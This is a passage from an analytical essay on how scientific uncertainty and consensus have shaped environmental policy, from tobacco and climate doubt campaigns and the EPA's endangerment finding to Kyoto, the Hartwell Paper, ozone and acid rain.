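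These documents are good evidence of what the companies intended, and in 2006 a federal judge found that the tobacco companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. The documents are weaker evidence of how much delay the campaigns caused, because nicotine addiction and the influence of senators from tobacco-growing states may also have contributed.

### From cigarettes to climate

Some of the same people worked on both tobacco and climate. Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had directed a medical research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds, later attacked the IPCC. Oreskes and Conway think that he and his closest allies acted less for money than from a Cold War fear that environmental regulation would lead to socialism. Their account is closer to Sarewitz's than it first appears, because it describes people with sincere political values choosing which science to believe.

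Steven Milloy, who ran the sound science coalition, served on a team that drafted a climate campaign for the American Petroleum Institute in 1998. The team wrote that victory would come when average citizens recognised the uncertainties in climate science. Yet a 1995 draft paper for members of the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group, had said that the sceptics' theories offered no convincing argument against the standard account of warming, though the final version left that section out.

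In 2002 the pollster Frank Luntz wrote a strategy memo for Republican candidates, which leaked the following year. Demeritt quotes its advice to "challenge the science". Luntz thought the scientific debate was closing but not yet closed, and warned that if voters came to believe the science was settled, "their views about global warming will change accordingly". He was relying on claim 3, or at least on voters believing it. In 2019 he told a Senate committee that he had been wrong about the climate.

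Officials could also add doubt from inside the government. In 2003 the White House demanded so many changes to the climate material in an EPA report that the agency's scientists deleted nearly all of it. Demeritt quotes a complaint in an internal memo that the caveats would create uncertainty where there was "essentially none".

Lahsen (2005), in *Technocracy, Democracy, and U.S. Climate Politics*, estimated that the American campaign relied on about ten scientists, compared with one or two in Germany, Sweden or England. She did not assume that they were wrong. Some had strong credentials, including Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and she pointed out that consensus does not decide what is true. She objected that wealthy backers gave a few people's opinions, which often had not been peer reviewed, far more influence than they would otherwise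 have had.

Lahsen used the case to challenge Funtowicz and Ravetz. She argued that American politics had been opening technical decisions to outside experts and citizens since the 1960s, but that the people with the most money and the best media access had gained the most. She wanted citizens to learn to judge sources, for example by checking for peer review.

She also reports that polls found widespread concern about warming and support for action, so the campaign had not persuaded most Americans. It may have mattered more by giving legislators a respectable reason to do nothing. But they also had objections that didn't require doubting the science. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that left developing countries without commitments or would seriously harm the American economy.

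### Writing the demand for proof into law

In December 2000 Congress passed two short paragraphs, now known as the Data Quality Act, inside a large spending bill. They required guidelines to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information that federal agencies publish, and let affected people ask for corrections. Jim Tozzi, a lobbyist who had worked for Philip Morris, helped write them.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, soon used the Act to challenge a government assessment of climate change. Demeritt quotes the CEI's argument that hypotheses "must be verified by observed data before they can be regarded as facts". If regulators had to meet that standard, they could never act on a forecast, because no one can verify a forecast for 2100 until 2100.

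CEI dropped its lawsuit in 2003, and in 2006 a federal appeals court held that the Act does not give anyone an enforceable right to a correction. Agencies still have to answer correction requests. When CEI used the Act to challenge the EPA's findings on greenhouse gases, Environmental Defense Fund (2019) replied that the agency had already dealt with the same complaints several times, starting in 2009.

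In 2018 the EPA proposed a rule to stop relying on studies whose underlying data were not public, which the rule's supporters called "secret science". The rule could have excluded a 1993 Harvard study that followed about 8,000 adults in six cities and found a death rate 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality, but outside scientists obtained the data under the same promise and largely confirmed the results in 2000.

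The final rule, published two weeks before President Trump left office in January 2021, gave such studies less weight instead of excluding them. On 27 January, a federal judge in Montana ruled that the EPA had wrongly treated the rule as a procedural matter that could take effect at once. He struck it down on 1 February at the new administration's request. He did not decide whether requiring public data helps regulators make better use of science.

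On 23 May 2025, Trump signed an executive order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science". It sets nine requirements for research that agencies use, including reproducibility, openness about uncertainty and unbiased peer review. Few scientists would object to these aims, but many objected to the enforcement, because the order puts political appointees in charge of handling alleged violations and lets agencies correct scientific information and refer staff for discipline. An appointee who dislikes a study can usually find a requirement that it fails. For example, nobody can reproduce the exposure in a study of people who breathed a city's air for 15 years.

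### The endangerment finding

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to regulate pollution from new vehicles that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Congress adopted this wording in 1977, after a court case over lead in petrol, so that the agency could act before anyone had proved harm. Congress thus decided how much evidence was enough, which is the value judgement Rudner described.

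In 2007 the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and in 2009 the EPA concluded that they endanger health and welfare. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), this *endangerment finding* drew on assessments by the IPCC and two American scientific bodies. The finding was the basis for limits on emissions from cars and lorries.

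The EPA proposed to rescind its 2009 endangerment finding in August 2025, partly on scientific grounds. It relied on a report by five scientists. Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report* describes them as sceptics hand-picked by the energy secretary. The proposal drew more than 570,000 comments, according to JD Supra's *9 Questions About EPA’s Rescission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on EPA Proposed Rule* commended the agency's courage. The US National Academies concluded that the harm from greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute", and campaigners quoted the phrase in Environmental Defense Fund's *EDF and Partners Vigorously Oppose Trump Administration Attacks on Endangerment Finding*.

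The agency then dropped the scientific argument. In the final rule, the EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), it declined to rely on the five scientists' report "for any aspect of this final action". It gave these reasons instead:

- The Act covers pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and global climate change is a different kind of problem.
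- Only Congress can make so large a policy choice, and it has not clearly authorised the EPA to make it.
- Regulating vehicles is futile, because eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would reduce warming by only about 0.013°C by 2050 and 0.037°C by 2100.

The EPA calculated the last figures using climate models, which it assumed to be valid for that purpose. It called the effect negligible, pointing out that measured global temperatures had varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025. This comparison is poor because temperatures rise and fall from year to year, while the extra warming would raise the average around which they vary.

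American vehicles produced about 4 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases in 2005. If 25 sources each produced 4 per cent, each could argue that cutting its own emissions would be futile, even though together they would be causing the whole problem. In 2009 the EPA answered this argument by saying that each contributor must do its part to avoid a tragedy of the commons. Climate models cannot determine whether a country should act on its small share of a large harm.

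The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026. States, cities and campaign groups are challenging it in a federal appeals court in Washington, led by the case *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. In July, many of them asked the court to pause the case because the EPA had replaced its futility analysis after the public had commented, using methods and data it had not disclosed. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, dismisses this complaint as trivial, though it resembles the EPA's own earlier complaint about "secret science". Lotshaw (2026), in *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*, reports that on 5 October the court refused young plaintiffs' request to suspend the repeal. It remains in force while the court considers whether it is lawful.

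On 17 September the EPA repealed some carbon limits for power plants, mostly on technical and economic grounds, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026). At the same time it proposed to repeal the rest, using reasoning from the earlier vehicle rule.

All this fits Sarewitz's expectation that people who cannot win a scientific argument will turn to a different kind. Oreskes and Conway could reply that decades of doubt had helped elect a government that wanted the repeal, and that the science was too strong for that government to risk defending the repeal on scientific grounds in court. The EPA said that, under its reading of the law, it did not need to resolve the scientific questions.

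### When stricter standards are reasonable

In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because it gave rats bladder cancer. Congress blocked the ban and required warning labels instead. Researchers later found that the tumours came from a process that does not occur in people, and in 2000 the government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens. The manufacturers had an obvious interest in demanding more evidence, but the later findings justified that demand.

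False alarms can be common even when every test is done honestly. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 chemicals, 40 of which are harmful. Its test detects 80 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It will flag 80 chemicals, 32 correctly and 48 wrongly.

Oreskes argued in the *New York Times* in 2015 that scientists' usual statistical threshold was too demanding for climate change. Schachtman (2015) criticised her argument in *Significance Levels are Made a Whipping Boy on Climate Change Evidence*. The threshold makes more sense for the laboratory than for the climate, because physicists already knew how carbon dioxide traps heat, whereas researchers testing chemicals in a laboratory start with no particular reason to suspect any one of them.

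Published research can also be unreliable. In 2012 Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis reported that scientists at the drug company Amgen could confirm only 6 of 53 landmark cancer studies. A regulator who relies on a single striking result takes a risk.

Regulators have used evidence selectively too. A federal judge ruled in 1998 that the EPA had reached its conclusion about second-hand smoke before doing the research and had chosen studies to support it. An appeals court threw out his ruling in 2002, but only because the report was not subject to court review. Later evidence supported the EPA's conclusion about lung cancer. In 2023 another court found that officials protecting right whales from lobster fishing had wrongly favoured worst-case assumptions. The EPA's inspector general reported in 2011 that the review of the main technical document behind the endangerment finding had not met all the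 government's requirements.

These cases justify outside checks and published methods, but not treating every unproved risk as zero. *Bullshit in SciPol* (2023) argues that people who call evidence unsound are often worried about the consequences of a mistake, and that they use the "sound science" slogan to avoid saying so. A manufacturer could instead say that a mistaken ban would eliminate 500 jobs, and others could compare that with the harm from waiting.

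### Does defending the consensus help?

Oreskes (2004), translated into Spanish as *Ciencia y política pública*, argues that policy neither can nor should wait for proof. Science rarely provides proof in the logical sense. At best, researchers reach a robust consensus that remains open to revision. She thinks scientists who try to meet demands for proof make the same mistake as the people who demand it.

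She had made the point in a talk reported in *Using science to perfect the world a tough proposition* (2003). In her imaginary "perfect world", the linear model works. Her first example of how the real world differs was Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), a book on pesticides that helped start the modern environmental movement. When the United States banned most uses of the insecticide DDT in 1972, there was strong evidence that it harmed birds but no proof that it caused cancer in people.

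Sarewitz and Pielke agree with nearly all of this. In their view, doubt delays action only because both sides accept that certainty must come first. If nobody accepted that, a lobbyist would gain nothing by showing that the evidence was uncertain. Lahsen gives them some support, since she found that activists on both sides of the American climate debate presented their preferred facts as beyond discussion.

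Oreskes disagrees with Sarewitz and Pielke about how to respond to false claims. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, Oreskes (2004) examined 928 abstracts of climate papers and found none that rejected the consensus that people were warming the planet. Politicians had been telling voters that scientists disagreed, and she thought somebody should correct that claim. Sarewitz and Pielke would answer that each correction keeps attention on the science, where Luntz wanted it, and suggests that the policy depends on who wins the scientific argument.

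In 2024 Bojana Većkalov and colleagues published an experiment with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. Telling people about the scientific consensus corrected their estimates of how many scientists agreed, and slightly increased their belief in climate change and their worry about it. It did not directly increase their support for public action. This result favours Sarewitz and Pielke's position, although a single message in an experiment can do little to counter a campaign that lasted decades.

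But they are wrong that doubt works only on people who demand certainty. In the invented example, Party B acts whenever it puts the probability of harm above 0.6. A campaign that lowered B's estimate from 0.7 to 0.5 would stop it from acting, and a scientist who corrected the false claims could persuade it to act again. The same correction would not sway a senator who accepts the science but objects to the treaty because it leaves out China.

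## Wicked problems and the Hartwell Paper's alternative to Kyoto

Some opponents of the Kyoto Protocol accepted climate science and wanted more action on warming. The protocol was a 1997 treaty in which rich countries agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012 to an average of about 5 per cent below the 1990 level. In *Time to ditch Kyoto* (2007), Gwyn Prins, of the London School of Economics, and Steve Rayner, an Oxford anthropologist, blamed the protocol's troubles on its design, whereas its supporters usually blamed the United States and Australia for staying out. Prins and Rayner thought diplomats had treated a "wicked" problem as a "tame" one.

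### Wicked and tame problems

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, made the terms "wicked problem" and "tame problem" well known. A tame problem can be very hard, but people agree on what it is and can tell when they have solved it, as with a chess puzzle. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), they argued that social problems such as poverty, by contrast, have no solutions "in the sense of definitive and objective answers". They listed ten properties of wicked problems. Four matter most here, and some fit climate change better than others.

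- *No definitive formulation.* What people need to know about the problem depends on how they hope to solve it. Someone who wants to replace coal needs to study power stations, while someone who wants to protect coasts needs to study sea walls. This fits climate change well, and is close to what other scholars call framing.
- *No stopping rule.* Nobody can tell when they have understood the problem well enough or done enough about it. This fits only partly. Climate scientists now expect warming to more or less stop once people no longer add carbon dioxide to the air overall, which gives emission cuts an end point. Coastal towns have no such point, because the sea will keep rising for centuries.
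- *No true-or-false solutions.* A carbon tax can be better or worse than a ban on coal, but it can't be correct. This fits, and it contradicts the strong reading of claim 4, that facts determine which policy is right.
- *Every attempt counts.* A city can't build a motorway to see whether it works and then put the neighbourhood back. A coal plant that will run for 50 years is similar. But one country can try a solar subsidy and others can copy it or avoid it.

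The last property also fits badly with Prins and Rayner's own advice. They wanted governments to try many policies at once, which they called "silver buckshot", and learn from the results. That is good advice only if people can learn from failed attempts without too much damage.

Political scientists have complained that the label "wicked" covers too much, because almost every policy problem, including how to run a school, involves conflicting values and has no final test of success. In 2019 Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe rejected the distinction between wicked and tame problems and argued that policy problems differ by degree. The label can also excuse inaction, since it lets a minister claim that a problem has no solution. Prins and Rayner did not use it to excuse inaction, but they did use it to dismiss Kyoto as a whole, even though some parts of the problem, such as capturing a particular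 gas at a factory, were fairly tame.

In *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (2012), Levin, Cashore and colleagues called climate change "super wicked" because it has four features beyond those of other wicked problems: time is running out, the people causing the problem are also trying to solve it, no central authority is strong enough to deal with it, and people irrationally put off the costs. They wanted policies that would constrain "our future selves" by becoming harder to reverse as more people came to depend on them.

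### Three borrowed agreements

In *The Wrong Trousers*, a longer essay also from 2007, Prins and Rayner argued that Kyoto's designers had copied three earlier successes. Officials preparing for the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio were under pressure to produce something quickly, so they used approaches they already knew.

| Earlier agreement | What the climate treaties took from it | Why it suited the earlier problem |
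|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaties of 1985 and 1987 | A general treaty followed by a protocol with targets, plus a scientific panel | A few companies made the gases and expected to find substitutes |
| US acid rain programme | Emission permits that polluters could trade | One gas, one industry and one legal system |
| START, the US–Soviet nuclear arms treaty | Targets, timetables and verification | Two countries and one technology, which their governments controlled |

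Carbon dioxide comes from nearly every part of every economy, and in the 1990s there was no cheap substitute for fossil fuels. No court could force a country to honour a permit it had sold. Prins and Rayner also thought the ozone precedent had encouraged a belief that growing scientific agreement would make governments converge on one policy. This belief combines claim 3 with part of claim 4. They thought it had made things worse, because politicians who disliked the only policy on offer became more receptive to people who denied the science.

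The comparison with the ozone treaties is convincing, since the climate treaties share their structure. The evidence about START is thinner, and consists mainly of the careers of people such as Al Gore, who as a senator was known for his work on both national security and the environment. Prins and Rayner also wrongly said that the American government had auctioned its acid rain permits, and contrasted this with Europe, which gave its carbon permits away and saw the price collapse. The Americans gave nearly all of theirs away too. Their scheme worked better mainly because its permits limited total emissions to well below what polluters had been emitting.

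Prins and Rayner's best evidence against Kyoto was how people made money from it. Russia and Ukraine had spare emission allowances to sell because their industries had shrunk after the fall of communism. Factories in developing countries could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a refrigerant. They cited an estimate by Michael Wara, a lawyer, that destroying the gas cost $31 million a year and would earn the producers $800 million.

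In *Kyoto*, a reply in *Nature*, the German climate physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber accepted many of these criticisms. He added that the protocol would have had a negligible effect on the climate even if it had worked perfectly, but he thought nobody had ever expected it to be more than a first step. He argued that without a global deal, local experiments would not put enough pressure on the big emitters in the one or two decades left. The blogger Clive Bates, quoted in openDemocracy's *Still not time to ditch Kyoto*, made a related objection that the alternative would "dissipate what political commitment already exists".

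### The Hartwell Paper

In December 2009 a UN conference in Copenhagen failed to produce a binding successor to Kyoto. Two months later, Prins gathered a group at Hartwell House, an English country house, to work out an alternative. *The Hartwell Paper* (Prins, Galiana and colleagues, 2010) had 14 authors, including Rayner, Sarewitz, Pielke and the geographer Mike Hulme.

The Hartwell Paper applies the critique of the linear model to climate policy, using a comparison borrowed from Pielke. If forecasters say that a tornado is coming, everybody takes shelter, because nobody wants to be hit. Doctors can inform a debate about abortion, but nobody expects them to settle it. The paper argues that politicians had presented climate policy as a problem like the tornado when it was more like abortion. Scientists and politicians claimed that the science dictated particular policies, so people who disliked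 those policies had a reason to attack the science.

Climate change resembles both cases. Almost everyone wants to keep their town from flooding, but people disagree about who should pay to prevent it and how much risk to accept.

Prins and colleagues therefore wanted to break climate policy into parts that people could support for other reasons. They proposed three goals:

- *Energy for everyone.* About 1.5 billion people had no electricity. Supplying them cheaply and securely would require sources other than fossil fuels, and so would lower the carbon content of energy.
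- *A healthy environment.* Soot from indoor fires killed about 1.8 million people a year and also warmed the climate. Governments could act against soot, smog and deforestation without waiting for a carbon treaty.
- *Resilience.* Every society is badly adapted to some of its weather, and can prepare for floods and droughts whatever is causing them.

Lower emissions would be a by-product. The Hartwell Paper argued that this indirect route would attract people who didn't care about the climate or distrusted climate scientists.

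The Hartwell Paper still relies on some climate science. It says that the measured rise in carbon dioxide "alone justifies action", even though the effects of that rise were uncertain. A rise in a harmless gas would not justify action, so the argument depends on physicists' reasons for thinking that carbon dioxide traps heat, which most of the paper's readers accepted.

The Japan Iron and Steel Federation, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association and two foundations helped fund the project. One author worked for a steel company and represented the federation. The Hartwell Paper praises Japanese steelmakers as a model of efficiency, so readers have reason to check that part against other sources, but the funding does not discredit the rest.

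### A small tax for research

Many economists want a carbon tax high enough to match the damage from emissions. Prins and colleagues thought this was unworkable. Estimates of the damage ranged from $15 to $300 per tonne of carbon, voters disliked high energy prices, and factories could move to countries without the tax. Above all, a high price would do little while people had no affordable alternative to fossil fuels.

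The Hartwell Paper proposed a low carbon tax that would rise slowly, with the revenue reserved for developing clean energy. It argued that companies would do too little of the necessary research because basic research is hard to patent. American energy firms spent 0.23 per cent of their revenue on research and development, compared with 20 per cent for drug companies.

The paper's argument does not depend on a particular tax rate, but $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide can serve as an illustration. At that rate, a tax on the roughly 33 billion tonnes the world emitted from fossil fuels in 2010 would have raised about $165 billion, several times what governments were spending on energy research. It would have added only about half a cent to the cost of a kilowatt-hour from coal, too little to change many people's behaviour.

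Prins and colleagues pointed to India, which had just announced a tax of 50 rupees a tonne on coal to pay for a clean energy fund. They said that how India managed the money would be "of the greatest interest". India later raised the rate to 400 rupees, but by 2018 it had spent less than a fifth of the revenue on the fund's projects. From 2017 it used the tax to compensate states for revenue they lost in a sales tax reform. Prins and colleagues had hoped that reserving the money would keep it away from politicians, but a later government can change the rule.

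### The Kaya identity

The paper's case for putting clean energy first uses an equation named after the Japanese engineer Yoichi Kaya:

*emissions = population × income per head × energy per unit of income × carbon per unit of energy*

It is true by definition, because everything on the right except carbon cancels out. For small changes, the yearly growth rates of the four factors add up approximately to the growth rate of emissions. These rates are illustrative:

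| Factor | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Population | +1% |
| Income per head | +2% |
| Energy per unit of income | −1.5% |
| Carbon per unit of energy | −0.3% |
| Emissions | about +1.2% |

Suppose a government wants emissions to fall by 3 per cent a year without limiting population or income. Energy per unit of income and carbon per unit of energy must then fall by a combined total of about 6 per cent a year, instead of the previous 1.8 per cent. If efficiency gains cut energy per unit of income by 2.5 per cent a year, carbon per unit of energy would still have to fall by about 3.5 per cent a year, more than ten times as fast as before.

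Prins and colleagues make the same point with a longer forecast. They say that if the world tripled its energy use by 2050 and halved its emissions, carbon per unit of energy would have to fall by 87 per cent. The correct figure is 83 per cent, since a half divided by three is about 0.17, but the mistake doesn't affect their argument. Even if energy use only doubled, carbon per unit of energy would have to fall by 75 per cent.

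The identity shows how much has to change but not which policy would change it. Its factors also affect each other. Cheap clean energy lowers the carbon in each unit of energy, but it may also lead people to use more energy.

### From caps to pledges

The countries that remained bound by Kyoto targets collectively met them, helped by the collapse of eastern European industry and the 2008 financial crisis. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that the commitments had cut emissions inside the participating countries by about 7 per cent. But they found no fall in the emissions caused by what those countries consumed, because imports replaced some domestic production. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. The Hartwell Paper's claim that Kyoto had accelerated nothing anywhere was too strong, but it was close to true for the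 world as a whole.

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments stopped trying to negotiate a cap for each country. Each country now writes its own pledge and is supposed to strengthen it every five years. Prins and Rayner had recommended a similar bottom-up approach. But Paris is also a treaty among nearly all the world's governments with a shared temperature goal, which Prins and Rayner had thought unhelpful. The combination is closer to what Schellnhuber wanted.

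Countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement are still too weak to meet its goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected warming this century of 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries carried out their pledges in full, and 2.8°C under existing policies. No one can enforce the pledges, and the United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

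### How solar power and batteries became cheap

The Hartwell Paper was right that cheap clean energy would matter a great deal. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, electricity from new large solar plants cost about 90 per cent less in 2024 than in 2010. The price of battery packs fell by a similar proportion, according to BloombergNEF, a research company.

The Hartwell Paper was less accurate about how this would happen. Prins and colleagues expected that it would take large technical breakthroughs, and doubted that subsidies could last. They warned that raising wind power from 2 to 20 per cent of American electricity would cost $20 billion a year in subsidies, and reported a backlash against solar subsidies in Germany and California.

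Critics of the paper can reply that those subsidies did much to make solar panels cheaper. From 2000 Germany guaranteed the owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years, and electricity customers paid for it. Other European countries followed, partly to meet climate and renewable energy targets. Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply these markets and learned to make panels cheaply. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012. The panels mostly used improved versions of a silicon cell that dated from the 1950s.

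The Hartwell Paper can be partly defended. It called for governments to be large early customers for new technology, and a guaranteed price for solar power does something similar. Research mattered too, especially for batteries. Micah Ziegler, Juhyun Song and Trancik attributed more than half of the fall in battery costs from the late 1990s to the early 2010s to research and development. China also had the mixed motives that the paper recommended using. The paper noted in 2010 that China was building clean energy partly for security, cleaner air and a lead in the market.

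Kyoto's share of the credit is uncertain. Germany passed a law in 1990 guaranteeing prices for renewable electricity, before any climate treaty existed, but European governments expanded such schemes while they had Kyoto targets to meet. Prins and colleagues treated emissions targets and innovation as rival priorities, whereas in Europe the targets helped create demand for new energy technology.

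The German guarantee also resembles what Levin and colleagues recommended, because it created thousands of panel owners with an interest in keeping it. Governments can still reverse such policies, as Spain did when it cut payments it had already promised. In 2022 the United States adopted large tax credits for clean energy in the Inflation Reduction Act. Congress cut many of them back in July 2025, even though the law had been presented as something other than climate policy and much of the resulting investment had gone to Republican districts.

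### Carbon prices

Prins and colleagues dismissed the European carbon market after its price had crashed repeatedly. Later studies were more favourable. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the market had prevented more than a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2008 and 2016, even though permits were cheap. The European Union then reduced the surplus of permits, and in early 2023 the price briefly reached 100 euros a tonne.

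Estimates of how much carbon pricing in general has cut emissions vary. Jessica Green's 2021 review found that most schemes had cut them by 0 to 2 per cent a year. A 2024 analysis of 21 schemes by Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found total cuts of 5 to 21 per cent, or 4 to 15 per cent after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. On these estimates, carbon pricing has not been a failure, but its effects are too small to achieve a 3 per cent yearly fall alone.

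In 2013 the Breakthrough Institute's *Deepening Democracy* still suggested that carbon taxes would work better than emissions trading in many countries. It also suggested at least doubling investment in clean energy innovation. Europe's experience suggests that the number of permits matters more than the choice between a tax and a permit market.

### Emissions as a by-product

The Global Carbon Project, a network of researchers, projected fossil carbon dioxide emissions of about 38 billion tonnes for 2025, a record and more than a tenth above the 2010 level. Emissions growth had slowed from around 3 per cent a year in the 2000s to less than 1 per cent in the decade to 2025. World output was growing at about 3 per cent a year, so emissions per unit of output were falling by roughly 2 per cent a year. In the illustrative example, they would have to fall by about 6 per cent a year.

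Progress on energy access was better. By 2023 the number of people without electricity had fallen to about 670 million, well below the 1.3 billion projected for 2030 in one scenario in the Hartwell Paper. But India connected hundreds of millions of people while generating most of its electricity from coal, which shows that a government can successfully pursue the paper's first goal and still increase emissions.

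Treating lower emissions as a by-product has a weakness, because clean energy can become cheap and still add to fossil fuels instead of replacing them, especially where coal plants have already been built. The Hartwell Paper gives people reasons to start without agreeing about the climate, but they cannot use those reasons to decide whether a 1 per cent rise in emissions is acceptable or a 3 per cent fall is necessary. That depends on how much harm further warming would do and how much they would pay to avoid it.

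## Whether firmer science has produced policy

Claim 3 of the linear model is that disagreement narrows as uncertainty falls. If that is right, governments should find it easier to agree as scientists become more certain. Defenders of the model often point to the ozone layer, where scientists found a danger and governments dealt with it. Critics point to climate change, where emissions have kept rising even as scientists have become steadily more certain. Acid rain in the United States is a useful third case because Congress paid for ten years of research before it acted.

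### Ozone

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, drift up there, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone.

| Date | Science | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | Congress holds its first hearings |
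| 1977–78 | | Congress sets a test for regulating CFCs, and the US bans most CFC sprays |
| 1979–84 | The US National Academy of Sciences cuts its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16 per cent to 2–4 per cent | The EPA proposes further limits in 1980, then lets them drop |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the ozone hole over Antarctica | |
| September 1987 | The cause of the hole is still in dispute | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol and agree to halve CFC use |
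| March 1988 | An international panel links the hole to CFCs | |
| 1990 | | Governments agree to phase CFCs out completely |

The test Congress set in 1977 was whether a substance "may reasonably be anticipated" to endanger health, the same wording as its test for vehicle pollution. Pielke and Betsill (1997), in *Policy for science for policy*, think this test mattered more than any later discovery, because Congress had decided in advance how much evidence would be enough. When the Reagan administration lost interest in CFCs, an environmental group sued the EPA in November 1984 for failing to apply the test. Early in 1985, before anyone had published anything about the ozone hole, the agency's new head agreed to negotiate. In the settlement, the EPA promised to take part in international work on CFCs.

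The falling estimates of ozone loss were misleading. The models behind them left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds, so none predicted a hole in which about 40 per cent of the ozone disappeared each spring. A government that had waited for the estimates to settle would have been falsely reassured in 1984. *Learning about ozone depletion* uses this history to argue that scientific learning can mislead policy makers when observations are few and the models are simple.

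Governments signed the Montreal Protocol without knowing what had caused the ozone hole. Richard Benedick, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the science was still speculative at the time and that 30 years of measurements showed no significant loss of ozone outside the polar regions. In December 1987, the EPA still assumed, for the purposes of its new rules, that the hole was unrelated to CFCs.

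Accounts differ on what the Ozone Trends Panel established in March 1988. Benedick says it implicated CFCs "beyond dispute". Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, says the panel agreed that ozone was declining worldwide but did not agree on why. The two accounts seem to describe different findings. The panel had strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, but said only that CFCs might explain all or part of the smaller losses over the northern hemisphere.

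A shared scientific assessment, though not certainty, came before the treaty. In 1985, about 150 scientists from many countries finished a three-volume review of the ozone layer. The National Academies' *Case Studies of Global Change Assessments* calls the review essential to breaking ten years of deadlock, because earlier national reviews had lacked enough standing abroad to support a treaty. This supports the practical argument for settling facts first, which is that opponents need common estimates to bargain with. Here the estimates were projections of what would happen if CFC use kept growing, and nobody had to prove that damage had already occurred.

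### Substitutes and profits

A rival explanation is that phasing out CFCs was cheap. Grundmann notes that five companies in four countries made most of the world's supply. American producers had lost most of the spray-can market to the 1978 ban and complained that their European competitors had not, so an international treaty would make competition fairer. Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's money in the air*, add that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that DuPont, the largest producer, could expect to earn more from their replacements.

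According to Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, DuPont had identified a leading replacement for its refrigerants in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. But engineers still had to test the replacements for toxicity and redesign equipment to use them, and DuPont had cut back this work in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely.

Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested whether substitutes for CFCs came before the Montreal Protocol. She counted American patents that mentioned any of 14 substitutes and compared them with patents on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. The number of patents on the substitutes was low and steady until 1987. It then rose by about 400 per cent, or by 135 per cent using a different method of comparison. She argues that if companies had been hiding finished inventions, patents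 should have jumped as soon as governments signed, but they climbed gradually.

This is good evidence against the claim that industry already had substitutes and merely allowed the treaty to happen, but weaker evidence that the treaty alone caused the inventions. The increase in patents became statistically significant in 1989, after both the treaty and the panel's report on the ozone hole, so companies could have been responding to either. Dugoua found a similar rise for substitutes that consumers never see, which makes public alarm an unlikely cause. But companies without worried customers could still have read the panel's report and expected stricter rules.

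### Acid rain

Coal-fired power stations release sulphur dioxide, which makes rain acidic. In 1980 Congress set up the ten-year National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) to find out how much damage acid rain did and what to do about it. Reason's *No Pap* (1990) put the program's cost at $500 million, and Sarewitz put it at about $600 million.

NAPAP was supposed to compare policies as well as study lakes. Its first assessment was due in 1985, but a new director moved funding towards natural science, and the group responsible for comparing policies was disbanded. The assessment came out two years late, and critics charged that its summary presented findings selectively. The assessments planned for 1987 and 1989 never appeared. Pielke and Betsill report that the final assessment came too late for the debate over the 1990 law, and that a congressional staff member called it "totally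 irrelevant".

Even on time, the findings might not have helped much. According to Reason, they upset everyone. Industrial pollution had caused most of the acidification in eastern lakes and streams, but only 4 per cent of the lakes sampled were acidic, and there was no evidence of crop damage. J. Laurence Kulp, NAPAP's former director of research, described the bills before Congress in 1990 as a "crash effort" that would cost tens of billions of dollars. Congress still passed one, which required a cut in sulphur dioxide of about 10 million tons a year. That figure had appeared in bills since the early 1980s, before NAPAP had found out very much.

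The politics had changed more than the science. President George H. W. Bush wanted an acid rain law, whereas Reagan had not. In 1989 a senator from Maine, whose lakes were at risk, replaced one from the coal state of West Virginia as Senate majority leader. Tradeable permits also made emissions cuts cheaper and more acceptable to coal states.

NAPAP (2010) gives a more flattering account, in which research by NAPAP and others in the 1980s "culminated in" the law. This is partly true, because the law used NAPAP's emissions inventory to define how much each power station released in 1985, and officials could hardly have issued permits without such figures. But Congress drew much more on the programme's record-keeping than on its conclusions about harm.

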